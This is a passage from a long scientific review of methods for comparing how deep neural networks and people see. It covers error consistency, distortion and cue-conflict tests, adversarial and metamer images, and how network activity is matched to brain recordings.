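The results on silhouettes are less clear. People got 75 per cent of them right on average and the networks 54 per cent, and accuracies that far apart limit κ between people and networks to about 0.56. People have similar accuracies to one another, so κ between people isn't limited in this way. Part of any gap on silhouettes therefore comes from the difference in accuracy, though a limit of 0.56 can't explain scores near zero on the other pictures.

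A later, larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers to 17 sets of altered images in a darkened room. The researchers showed the same images to several people so they could measure how consistent people are with each other. They calculated κ separately for each kind and strength of distortion, then averaged the results.

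By then the networks had nearly closed the accuracy gap with people. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than the average person across the 17 sets, and adding training data improved accuracy more than any change in architecture. The networks still made different mistakes from people, although the difference shrank on many of the sets as the training data grew. Networks with very different training goals continued to make the same mistakes as one another.

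The experimenters showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds and then flashed a pattern of noise, to limit the feedback between visual areas that most networks lack. This makes the comparison fairer to the networks, but it also restricts human vision. Netta Ollikka and colleagues reported in 2024 that people beat deep networks at recognising objects in unusual poses, provided they have enough time. A machine could therefore match people who see an image briefly but not people who have longer to look.

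### How much of the score is noise?

Until recently, researchers usually published error consistency as a single number with no margin of error. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) estimated this margin by randomly resampling the trials thousands of times, recalculating κ each time, and taking the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the results. In simulations with 400 trials, this range was about 0.2 wide, roughly the same as the difference the 2021 study found between people and machines.

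A reanalysis of the 2021 data supported the main finding that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because each network's range overlapped its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, a network trained on images with captions came top, but any of the top ten could have been second. Showing that a brain-like network makes mistakes more like people's than an ordinary network does requires a difference larger than these margins, and many published differences are smaller.

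Klein and colleagues also found a simple way to interpret κ. If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result on a fraction of the items and answers independently on the rest, κ equals the fraction copied. When the accuracies differ, κ also reflects the mismatch, so a network's error consistency could fall just because the network became more accurate. If a network got every picture right, its observed and expected agreement with a person would both equal the person's accuracy, and κ would be 0 however the network worked.

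They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75 per cent, never above 90. The copying interpretation works best when people get exactly half the items right, because κ then equals the copied fraction whatever the machine's accuracy. But people get discouraged when they fail that often, so 75 per cent is a compromise.

### Distortions the internet does not contain

Blur and noise stopped being good tests once networks began to train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them blurred or noisy. A network that recognises blurred pictures may simply have trained on many of them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that almost never occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs with matching colours, another covers it with small patches cut from unrelated pictures, and a third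 lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. Each distortion has five strengths, from one that barely affects recognition to one that makes it nearly impossible.

Nineteen students classified 11,400 of these images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one. The best student got 55 per cent right on average, and the best of the 58 specialised vision networks got 67.5 per cent. The networks did far better than people on the grid and when patches or geometric shapes hid most of the object. At the highest strength, the patches covered about 92 per cent of it. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks were using whatever scraps of background remained, which would mean they beat people through the kind of shortcut that the cow on the beach exposes. On mosaics, the best student was ahead, by 58 per cent to 54.

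The paper gives the range of error consistency (κ) between networks and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in one passage and 0 to 0.4 in another. Li and colleagues conclude that better networks have not become more human-like, and even that better performance on such images now indicates less human-like vision. Their evidence has two problems. Only one person saw each image, so they can't measure how consistent people are with one another, and a κ of 0.45 might be low or close to the human level. The networks' higher accuracy also limits κ. The average student got 47 per cent right, so a network that got 67.5 per cent right can't score above about 0.60 against that student.

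Mixing easy and hard images creates the opposite problem. If two observers are each right on 90 per cent of lightly distorted images and 30 per cent of heavily distorted ones, and their mistakes are unrelated within each group, their consistency (κ) within each group is 0. When the groups are pooled, accuracy is 60 per cent, expected agreement is 0.52 and observed agreement is 0.70, so κ rises to 0.375 only because both observers find heavy distortion harder. Li and colleagues describe comparing each network with one list of all the human answers. If that list mixes the five distortion strengths, some of the consistency they report reflects only this shared difficulty.

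### Distortions graded by human difficulty

Blur radius and noise level are in different units, so it isn't obvious how much blur is as bad as a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put both on one scale by measuring how much each distortion lowers people's accuracy. They convert accuracy *a* to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, then count how many standard deviations people's average falls below their average on undistorted images. The undistorted average was about 2.14 on the converted scale, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people's accuracy drops to 70 per cent, the converted value is 0.85 and the distortion scores about −4.6, whether it is blur, noise or loss of contrast.

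Xu and colleagues regraded images and answers from the 2021 study this way and tested 31 networks. They excluded the most extreme distortions, under which people did no better than guessing and hardly agreed with one another. They then divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement among people, separately for mild and strong distortions.

Convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers under mild distortion, but less human-like ones under strong distortion, where their agreement with people fell to almost nothing on some distortions. (One sentence in the paper's introduction states the reverse, but its rankings and statistical tests support the account given here.) Networks trained on images together with text were among the most human-like in both conditions. None of the 31 networks agreed with people as closely as people agree with each other.

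The reversal shows that testing under a single condition can be misleading. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may agree with people under mild distortion because an object's shape and texture still indicate the same answer, so an observer who uses shape will usually agree with one who uses texture. Strong distortion destroys the fine texture, so the two cues no longer indicate the same answer. A claim that a system generalises like people therefore needs tests at several levels of difficulty, and strong distortions are more informative, up to the point where people themselves are guessing.

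The study had only four people for each condition. Its networks are mostly several years old, so a current system might do better. Xu and colleagues also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because most of the networks that learned from text also learned from far more images.

### Who gets mistaken for whom

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues add a second score, misclassification agreement. It measures how often two observers choose the same wrong label for the images they both get wrong. Under mild distortion, several networks came close to the human level on this score, so some pictures seem to lead people and machines to the same wrong answer.

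*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines whether observers mistake one category for another as often as the reverse. If an observer labels 8 per cent of cats "dog" but only 3 per cent of dogs "cat", that pair has an asymmetry of 5 percentage points. With 16 categories there are 120 pairs. The paper measures breadth, the share of pairs with any asymmetry, and strength, the average size of the asymmetry in those pairs.

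One study used about 83,000 human answers to images with 12 kinds of distortion. People had a breadth of 0.71, or about 85 pairs of categories, and a strength of 4.2 points. The networks had a breadth of 0.54, or about 64 pairs, and a strength of 14.1 points. When a distorted image confuses people, their answers lean slightly towards many categories, whereas the networks' wrong answers are concentrated in a few. The favoured categories also change much more from one distortion to the next for networks than for people.

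Training networks on distorted images did not make them human-like in this respect. In some of them, strength fell to between 2.5 and 3 points, below the human value, but breadth stayed between 0.50 and 0.58. Caglar and colleagues also examined several newer networks that rank as the most human-like on error consistency. With the data pooled across distortion levels, these networks had a breadth of 0.50, compared with 0.92 for people. So a network can fail on many of the same pictures as a person and still give answers that a person wouldn't.

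Breadth is an unreliable measure because it counts every inequality, however tiny, so observers who make more mistakes over more trials will show more inequalities. Caglar and colleagues found that individual people have a lower breadth than the group, and attributed this to having fewer trials per person. The finding about strength is more reliable, because each individual's value lay between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while the ordinary networks' values lay between 12 and 15. All of these results depend on a choice of 16 broad categories, since nobody has collected matching human answers for a larger set.

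### A cat in an elephant's skin

Distortions show that two strategies differ, but they are a clumsy way to find out which features each one uses. A more direct test puts two conflicting features in one image. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to repaint one picture with the surface pattern of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled this image "Indian elephant" with 64 per cent confidence, and its next guesses were a kind of lemur and a black swan.

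Shape bias is the fraction of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. In the original experiments, people's shape bias was about 0.96 and ResNet-50's about 0.22. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape bias rose to about 0.81. This suggests the texture strategy came from the photographs as much as from the network's design. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported 0.87 for a very large vision transformer, so ordinary scaling has also closed most of the gap. Researchers have since used the score to judge other interventions, including training that imitates how a child's eyesight develops.

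A human-like shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like generalisation. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues included five networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The more of this training a network had, the higher its shape bias, but the more vulnerable it was to random damage to the image. Turning pictures by 90 degrees, which people cope with easily, cut accuracy by half.

Researchers have also criticised the test itself. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network whose answers match the shape 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent of the time has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that scores 80 and 20 per cent, even though the first recognises hardly anything. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become worse at recognising textures and no better at recognising shapes.

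Networks' answers usually match neither the shape nor the texture of a picture, so their measured shape bias can depend on which labels they may choose. Kim and colleagues report that when ordinary convolutional networks can choose any label they know, on average 4 per cent of their answers match the shape and 21 per cent the texture. With only a short list of labels, the figures are 20 and 30 per cent. Shape bias is the share of shape matches among the answers that match either feature. Calculated from these averages, it is 0.16 with all the labels and 0.40 with the short list, for the same networks and pictures.

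The pictures also make shape easier to recognise than texture. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in the original images and in a new set of their own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement with each other was 0.73 for the shapes in the original images but only 0.29 for the textures. If people can't make out the texture, their preference for shape is partly forced. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the repainted textures still contain colours and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when unsure.

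These criticisms make it hard to trust the exact figure of 0.96 or comparisons between two networks with similar shape biases. But the difference between people and the networks of 2018 was too large to come from a few unclear textures. Each image in the new set by Kim and colleagues contains only a shape or only a texture, and people identify both well. Separate scores for shape and texture are more useful than a ratio.

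### Pictures made to expose a network

The tests described so far all use photographs altered in some fixed way. Experimenters can also use the network to create the picture, starting from noise or a photograph and changing the pixels step by step until the network responds as they want.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made images they call model metamers. The term comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look identical. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted a picture of random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. The network classified the resulting noise-like picture as it had classified the photograph. If people and the network ignored the same differences between images, people would recognise the new picture too.

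People could usually recognise pictures (metamers) that matched the original at an early stage of a network, but those that matched it at a late stage often looked like meaningless texture. The same happened with networks that recognise speech. Other networks couldn't recognise the pictures either, so each network was ignoring differences that the others did not. Training against adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognise but didn't remove the problem.

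A search that starts from noise can find pictures that a network treats as the same but people see as different. This is strong evidence that the networks don't discard the same information as people. But there are vastly more noise-like pictures than natural ones, so the search will tend to end at something strange even if the network would never confuse two things it might encounter in the world. The test also can't find pictures that people see as the same but the network treats as different, because that would require similar access to a person's brain.

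Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2020) compared neural networks using controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks confidently classify differently. For example, they adjusted an image until one network classified it as a 3 and another as a 7, then asked people how likely each digit was. At least one of the networks had to differ from people's judgements. Even thousands of ordinary digits would reveal little about which network is more like people, because nearly every network classifies them correctly.

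The network that best predicted people's judgements of digits recognises an image by working out how well a model of each digit could have produced it, a form of analysis by synthesis. For small photographs of objects, the best predictor was a network that combined models of this kind with ordinary classification. In both cases, networks that learned what images are like did better than those that learned only to label them, though none predicted people's judgements fully. The result gives some support to analysis by synthesis as an account of human vision, but digits and tiny photographs are very different from ordinary scenes, and the method can only rank the networks included in the test.

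An adversarial example is the extreme case, a picture that a network labels differently from almost everyone. Some researchers have wondered whether people are entirely immune to such pictures. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess which label the machine had given. When the alternative was a random label, people picked the machine's label about three quarters of the time. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2020 that the agreement was much weaker and more variable than this implied, and depended heavily on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose. The agreement also doesn't show that people saw the images as the machine did, because they were asked only to guess its answer.

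Later experiments avoid that objection by asking people about their own perception. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that fooled many networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations shifted people's answers towards the wrong label. Turning the same alteration upside down before adding it had less effect, so the shift didn't come merely from degrading the picture.

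Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) altered one copy of a photograph so that neural networks would classify it as a cat, and another so that they would classify it as something else, such as a truck. They then asked people, with no time limit, which copy looked more like a cat. People chose the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256.

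People respond a little to some of the patterns that mislead networks, which suggests that the patterns carry real information about objects and aren't just faults in a particular network. But an alteration that makes a network confidently wrong about a photograph only slightly biases a person's choice between two nearly identical pictures, and the person still sees what the photograph shows. When judging whether people and networks use the same strategy, this difference matters more than the small overlap.

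### Questions that people find easy

Current AI systems can answer questions about pictures in words, so researchers no longer need to restrict the answers to 16 categories. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

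The questions come in families of four close variants, and 18 models answered them repeatedly. The best five were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but their average fell to 86 per cent when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across variants and repeated attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks ranging from reading text in images to tracking moving objects.

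Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failures don't measure how often models fail in general, but they still give evidence of how models reach their answers. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can almost always count them in a similar one, so a system that succeeds on the first and fails on the second is probably not counting in the same way. With the distorted photographs, by contrast, networks named objects that people could barely see.

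But a question that nearly everyone answers correctly can't show whether a machine makes the same mistakes as people, because there are too few human mistakes to compare. Easy questions work best as a first filter, and difficult images are still needed to compare mistakes.

### A battery of tests

Someone who claims that a brain-like system sees as people do could run these tests in the following order, which puts tests that need little effort and can refute the claim early.

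1. **Measure people against people.** Several people should judge the same images, with the same choice of answers and the same time to look as the machine effectively has. Repeating some images for the same person shows how often people disagree even with themselves. Wherever people's mistakes agree no more than chance would predict, drop the images, because no machine could do better.
2. **Ask easy questions, repeatedly and with small variations.** If the system fails on some variants that people find trivial, the claim needs narrowing before anyone spends money on a laboratory study.
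3. **Compare accuracy on distortions that are new to the machine.** Grade them by human difficulty and include levels at which people get around three quarters right. A machine that matches people on mild distortions and collapses on strong ones has probably found a different route to the same answers.
4. **Calculate error consistency at each level separately.** Use at least 1,000 trials per observer, give the margin of error, and set the score beside both the human-to-human score and the highest value that the accuracies allow.
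5. **Compare the wrong answers.** Check whether the machine picks the same wrong label as people, and whether its confusions are spread out or pile up in a few categories.
6. **Set shape against texture.** First confirm that people can recognise both in the images. Then report the machine's accuracy on each, over its full range of labels, alongside any ratio.
7. **Build images from the networks themselves.** Controversial stimuli are the best choice when there is a rival to compare, such as the same network without its brain-like feature, because every image then separates the two. Metamers and adversarial alterations can follow if the experimenters have access to the network's internal activity. These tests are the most severe, but failing them is also the hardest result to interpret, since the images may be unlike anything that either a person or the machine will ever meet.

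## Can comparing internal activity settle the question?

Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list, but you could tell them apart by watching the computer's memory while they ran. Some neuroscientists hope to compare visual strategies in a similar way, by showing a monkey and a network the same photographs and comparing the activity of the monkey's neurons with that of the network's units. They may then not have to guess at a strategy from mistakes.

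Comparing a network's internal activity with the brain's requires a rule for matching the two. One layer of a network may have tens of thousands of units, while electrodes sample a hundred or so sites in the brain, and no unit has an obvious partner among the neurons. Much of the disagreement about these comparisons is over which rule to use.

### Predicting neurons from units

Neural predictivity is how well a network's internal activity predicts the recorded responses of real neurons to the same images. It is a large part of the Brain-Score benchmark, whose procedure *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) sets out. Experimenters show monkeys a large set of images while electrodes record from V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, and from inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage that is important for recognising objects. They average each site's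 response from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appears. Then they run the same images through a network and find, for each site, the weighted sum of units that best reproduces its responses:

predicted response = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Each *a* is the activity of one unit, each *w* is that unit's weight, and *b* is a constant. The experimenters fit the weights on 90 per cent of the images and test the predictions on the other 10 per cent, repeating this until every image has been used for testing. The network's score is usually that of the layer that predicts best.

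A sum with enough weights can fit almost anything. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used 2,560 images and 168 recording sites in IT, so a layer of 50,000 units would have about 20 times more weights than images to fix them. Researchers therefore restrict the fit. Brain-Score reduces the units to 25 combined signals. Other groups use ridge regression, which minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for large weights:

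‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *y* lists the recorded responses, *X* holds the activity of every unit for every image, and a larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

A neuron's response to the same picture also varies from one showing to the next, and no network could predict that variation. Experimenters therefore repeat each image, average the responses and check how well one half of the repeats agrees with the other. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), for example, averages IT responses over 50 showings and uses sites where this agreement exceeds 0.7. If the averaged responses have a reliability of 0.81, even a perfect model would correlate with them at only √0.81 = 0.9. Researchers correct for this by dividing a network's correlation by that maximum, so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

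### Comparing what each system treats as alike

Representational similarity analysis compares which items each system treats as similar, so it doesn't require matching units to neurons. Suppose people rate how different a dog, a wolf and a car are, and a network sorts photographs of them by background. If the wolf and the car are both photographed in snow, the network puts them closest together.

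| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Network's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wolf and car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The ranks differ by 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. With three pairs, the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 6)/(3 × (3² − 1)) = −0.5

so the two systems tend to disagree about what resembles what. Three pairs are far too few to prove anything, but 1,000 photographs give 499,500 pairs. The same arithmetic works for brain recordings, where the distance between two images is usually 1 minus the correlation between the patterns of activity they produce.

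This method can give different similarity scores to two networks that always give identical answers. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) points out that a unit's activity can grow by any factor without changing the network's output, provided its outgoing connections shrink by the same factor. The unit then counts for more in the distances between images, so those distances change. A weighted sum can undo the rescaling by adjusting its weights, but the same flexibility lets it find a match where it shouldn't.

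### A rise and then a fall

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in monkey IT did. The trained network matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. Many researchers hoped that better object recognition would keep bringing better models of the brain, and for some years it did.

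Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this has stopped. On Brain-Score, the match to IT improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, where networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the match got worse. The trend lines follow the best-matched networks at each level of accuracy, so the claim is that even the most brain-like of the very accurate networks match IT less well than some less accurate ones.

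Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different points within each picture. Of the hundreds of networks they tested from a public library, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). Higher accuracy and more training data went with a better match among the less accurate networks, but no design choice they examined did among the more accurate ones, including size, architecture and the variety of training data.

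Their third comparison used feature-importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that an observer relies on. The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a network to recognise an object by highlighting the parts that identify it. Different players highlighted much the same parts. The researchers made the networks' maps by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would alter the decision. An older network trained to resist adversarial examples came closest to people, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply in more accurate networks, which relied more on things such as backgrounds and watermarks.

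In *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis that Serre supervised, Fel (2024) reports that maps of this kind could reveal a network's bias in simple cases but helped people little in complex ones, because they show which parts of an image a network relies on but not which features it uses there. A person and a network might both rely on a dog's head, the person on its outline and the network on its fur. Matching maps are therefore weaker evidence that a person and a network share a strategy than differing maps are that their strategies differ.

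Linsley and colleagues compared networks that differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying size and training data systematically, and found a plateau instead of a fall. They fitted one curve to the match with the brain and another to the match with behaviour, measured by whether networks confuse the same objects as primates do:

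brain score = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06)

*C* is the amount of computing used in training. The match with the brain levels off at 0.48 however large *C* gets, and training without labels gave the same plateau. The match with behaviour can keep rising towards perfect, but the exponent is so small that halving the remaining gap would take 2^(1/0.06), or roughly 100,000, times as much computing. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Still, a network can evidently become more like primates in its mistakes without becoming more like them in its activity, at least as Brain-Score measures it.

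### Larger models that learn without labels

Some of the largest vision models are self-supervised, which means they learn without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of an image or by learning that two altered copies show the same scene. Recent results for these models look better. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained versions of Meta's DINOv3 and compared them with functional MRI scans of eight people who each viewed thousands of scenes. These scans track blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The average correlation rose steadily with size, from 0.096 for a network with 21 million connections to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Most of the gain was in higher areas, with little in V1.

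A fifty-fold increase in size therefore raised the measure by 0.011, whereas training from scratch had raised it from about 0.03 to 0.09. This is evidence against the decline that Linsley and colleagues reported, but it doesn't refute it. Raugel and colleagues tested only one family of networks, and each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, which can hide differences that electrodes would detect.

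The choice of layer can also create or hide a trend. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) covers the reverse task, identifying what a person saw from recordings of their brain. Larger vision models appeared to give no benefit when researchers used the final layer, but they helped when researchers used intermediate layers. Layer choice can't explain the decline on Brain-Score, though, because that score already uses the best layer of each network.

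*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a large self-supervised model trained on video, scored highest on both linear prediction and representational similarity. But several very different networks did about as well in most brain regions, including some trained to pair images with captions and one trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions.

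With linear prediction, the best networks predicted one person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes this standard, counting a model as brain-like if it resembles a brain as closely as brains resemble each other. Höfling and colleagues think this is too lenient, and also require a network's layers to match how well each brain region predicts the others. Each region of the visual cortex predicts some regions well and others badly, in a profile that is much the same from person to person, so a layer that resembles V1 should have V1's profile. No network reproduced these profiles as closely as people's brains reproduce each other's, and the requirement ruled out V-JEPA 2 for most regions. Under linear prediction, V-JEPA 2 had matched V1 and much later areas about equally well, which a good model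 of V1 shouldn't do.

A more basic reason to doubt that these scores measure strategy is that untrained networks can score well. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort images into as few as eight broad categories matched higher visual areas, in both people and monkeys, at least as well as a network trained on 1,000 categories. In monkey V1, the best match was a network with no training. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) finds that ordinary training improves the match to V1 only modestly over random connections, and that hand-designed filters do much better than either. A network with random connections can't recognise a cow on grass or anywhere else, so its good score in V1 can't come from a strategy for recognising objects.

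### A clock that predicts another clock

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers is the best-known critic of these comparisons. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two work quite differently. They argue that a model can likewise predict brain activity well through entirely different mechanisms.

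Features often occur together in photographs, so a model unit can predict a neuron's activity while responding to a different feature. Suppose a neuron responds to round things of any colour, and nearly all the round things in the test images are oranges and basketballs. A unit that responds only to the colour orange would predict the neuron well. One picture of a green apple would expose the difference, but its effect would disappear in an average over thousands of other images. The Brain-Score images for IT vary the size, position and orientation of objects, but the benchmark combines the results for all of them into a single number.

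Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments instead, in which researchers change one feature and predict what will happen. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one in which a network classified objects as well as people did until the experimenters rearranged the parts, so that what had been above was now below. People then changed their answers but the network didn't, because it relied on the parts and not on their arrangement.

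*Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a reply by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues to their commentators, adds that the match with brain activity gets much weaker when the test includes unfamiliar objects. As with the cow on the beach, fitting the weights and testing them on the same kind of picture can't reveal a shortcut. The reply also shows how correcting for noise can make a model look better than it is. A 2021 study reported that the best language model it tested predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variance in people's brain responses to written sentences, but in three of its four data sets the explainable variance was only 4 to 10 per cent of the total.

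Several commentators agreed that the networks fail in these ways but rejected the pessimism. Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, list many human visual effects that networks don't reproduce. They expect today's limitations to disappear as others have, and cite networks that now rely more on shape than texture. They also argue that an explanation that predicts nothing can't be trusted. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, blame the data and the learning algorithms. Others complained that the older psychological models Bowers defends can't recognise what a photograph shows at all.

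Bowers and colleagues answer that they proposed testing networks more severely, not abandoning them. They are right that a high score is poor evidence of a shared mechanism, and Wichmann and colleagues are also right that the failures of particular networks don't show that no network could succeed.

The usual test also predicts in only one direction, from the network's units to the neurons. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 units carry the same signals as IT neurons. The weighted sum can draw on those and ignore the other 900, so the network scores well even if the 900 largely determine its answers. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore also tried to predict the units from the neurons. Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that could not be predicted from the neurons, whereas predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's worked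 equally well in both directions. The reverse test is not conclusive, because electrodes record only a tiny sample of IT and the unrecorded neurons might account for some of the unpredicted units.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses how flexible the mapping between a network and a brain should be. It proposes finding the kind of mapping that aligns one animal's brain with another's, then using that kind, and nothing more flexible, to compare networks with brains.

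### Do capable models end up alike?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued nearly the opposite in 2024. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when their architectures differ or one learns from images and another from text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, because the networks would all be approaching a single description of the same world. One of their reasons is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. If brains face the same pressure, engineers might get brain-like representations without trying to copy the brain.

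*The Platonic Universe* (2025) tested the idea on images of galaxies. It compared pairs of models by finding each galaxy's nearest neighbours according to each model and measuring how much the two lists overlapped. Models that performed better generally agreed more with the others, as the hypothesis predicts, but DINOv3 was an exception. Its smaller versions learn by imitating one very large version, the teacher. On images from the James Webb telescope, the version with 86 million connections agreed with the teacher more than the version with 21 million did (31.3 per cent against 27.8), but agreed slightly less with unrelated models (22.4 per cent against 23.0).

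Agreement between networks is also not evidence that they agree with people. In the behavioural studies, networks with very different designs made the same mistakes as one another but different ones from humans, so even if they are converging, they are not converging on human vision. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) gives a reason to expect this difference. Brains gained their capacity under constraints of evolution and development that artificial networks don't share, so scaling up may improve predictions of the brain without reproducing its mechanisms.

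Höfling and colleagues suggest that much of the similarity between networks and brains comes from general-purpose features suited to the statistics of natural scenes, and that these features are compatible with many ways of recognising an object. Other results fit this explanation. Raugel and colleagues found that training on satellite images or microscope pictures of cells also made networks more like the human brain, though less so than training on ordinary photographs. Networks trained to sort images into eight categories also matched the brain no worse than those trained to sort them into 1,000. If demanding tasks pushed networks towards the brain's solution, the eight-category networks should have matched it less well.

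### Interfering with the units

Activity can be present in a network without affecting its answers. Researchers can find out which activity matters by changing it and checking whether the answers change. For example, they could silence the units in the grass classifier that respond to grass. If the classifier then failed to recognise cows, they would know it had relied on the grass, without having to test it on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

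The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and some units in artificial neural networks have similar preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in those regions. Researchers tested this by removing the units and refitting the predictions, then by using those units alone.

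Sexton and Love (2022) replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a linear transformation of the brain's response to the same picture, then ran the later layers as usual. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, which they took as evidence that the brain's and the network's representations are alike. Bowers and colleagues reply that accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to under 10 in one experiment, and from about 58 to under 2 in another. Noise in the brain recordings might explain part of that loss. But they also object that brain signals about shape could drive network units that respond to texture, so even higher accuracy would not prove that the two representations match.

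Networks have also helped experimenters to control real neurons. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review, describes how Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design texture-like images to excite particular sites in monkey V4. The images drove those sites 39 per cent above their highest response to natural pictures. Designing such images is harder than predicting responses to more photographs of the same kind, so the network must have captured something real about what excites those sites. This doesn't show that the network uses the signals as the monkey does.

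In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that the network units that best matched IT were better than the worst-matched units at predicting how well people and monkeys tell objects apart. So the overlap with the brain seems to include signals that matter for recognition. If the units behind a network's answers had no counterpart in the brain, its agreement with people on familiar pictures would be a poor guide to what it would do with new ones.

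A stronger test would make the same change in both systems. Experimenters can temporarily silence a patch of a monkey's IT and record which pictures the monkey then gets wrong. They could also silence the best-matched units in a network and calculate the error consistency between the monkey and the network. If both began to fail on the same pictures, that would be good evidence that they use those signals for the same purpose.

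## Does copying the brain's structure make networks generalise like people?

To find out which feature of a network makes it more like a person, an experimenter can change one feature of an ordinary network to match the brain, train both versions on the same images, and test them on new ones. Comparing finished networks with brains can't show which feature is responsible, because the networks differ from each other in many ways.

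### A monkey's visual cortex at the front of a network

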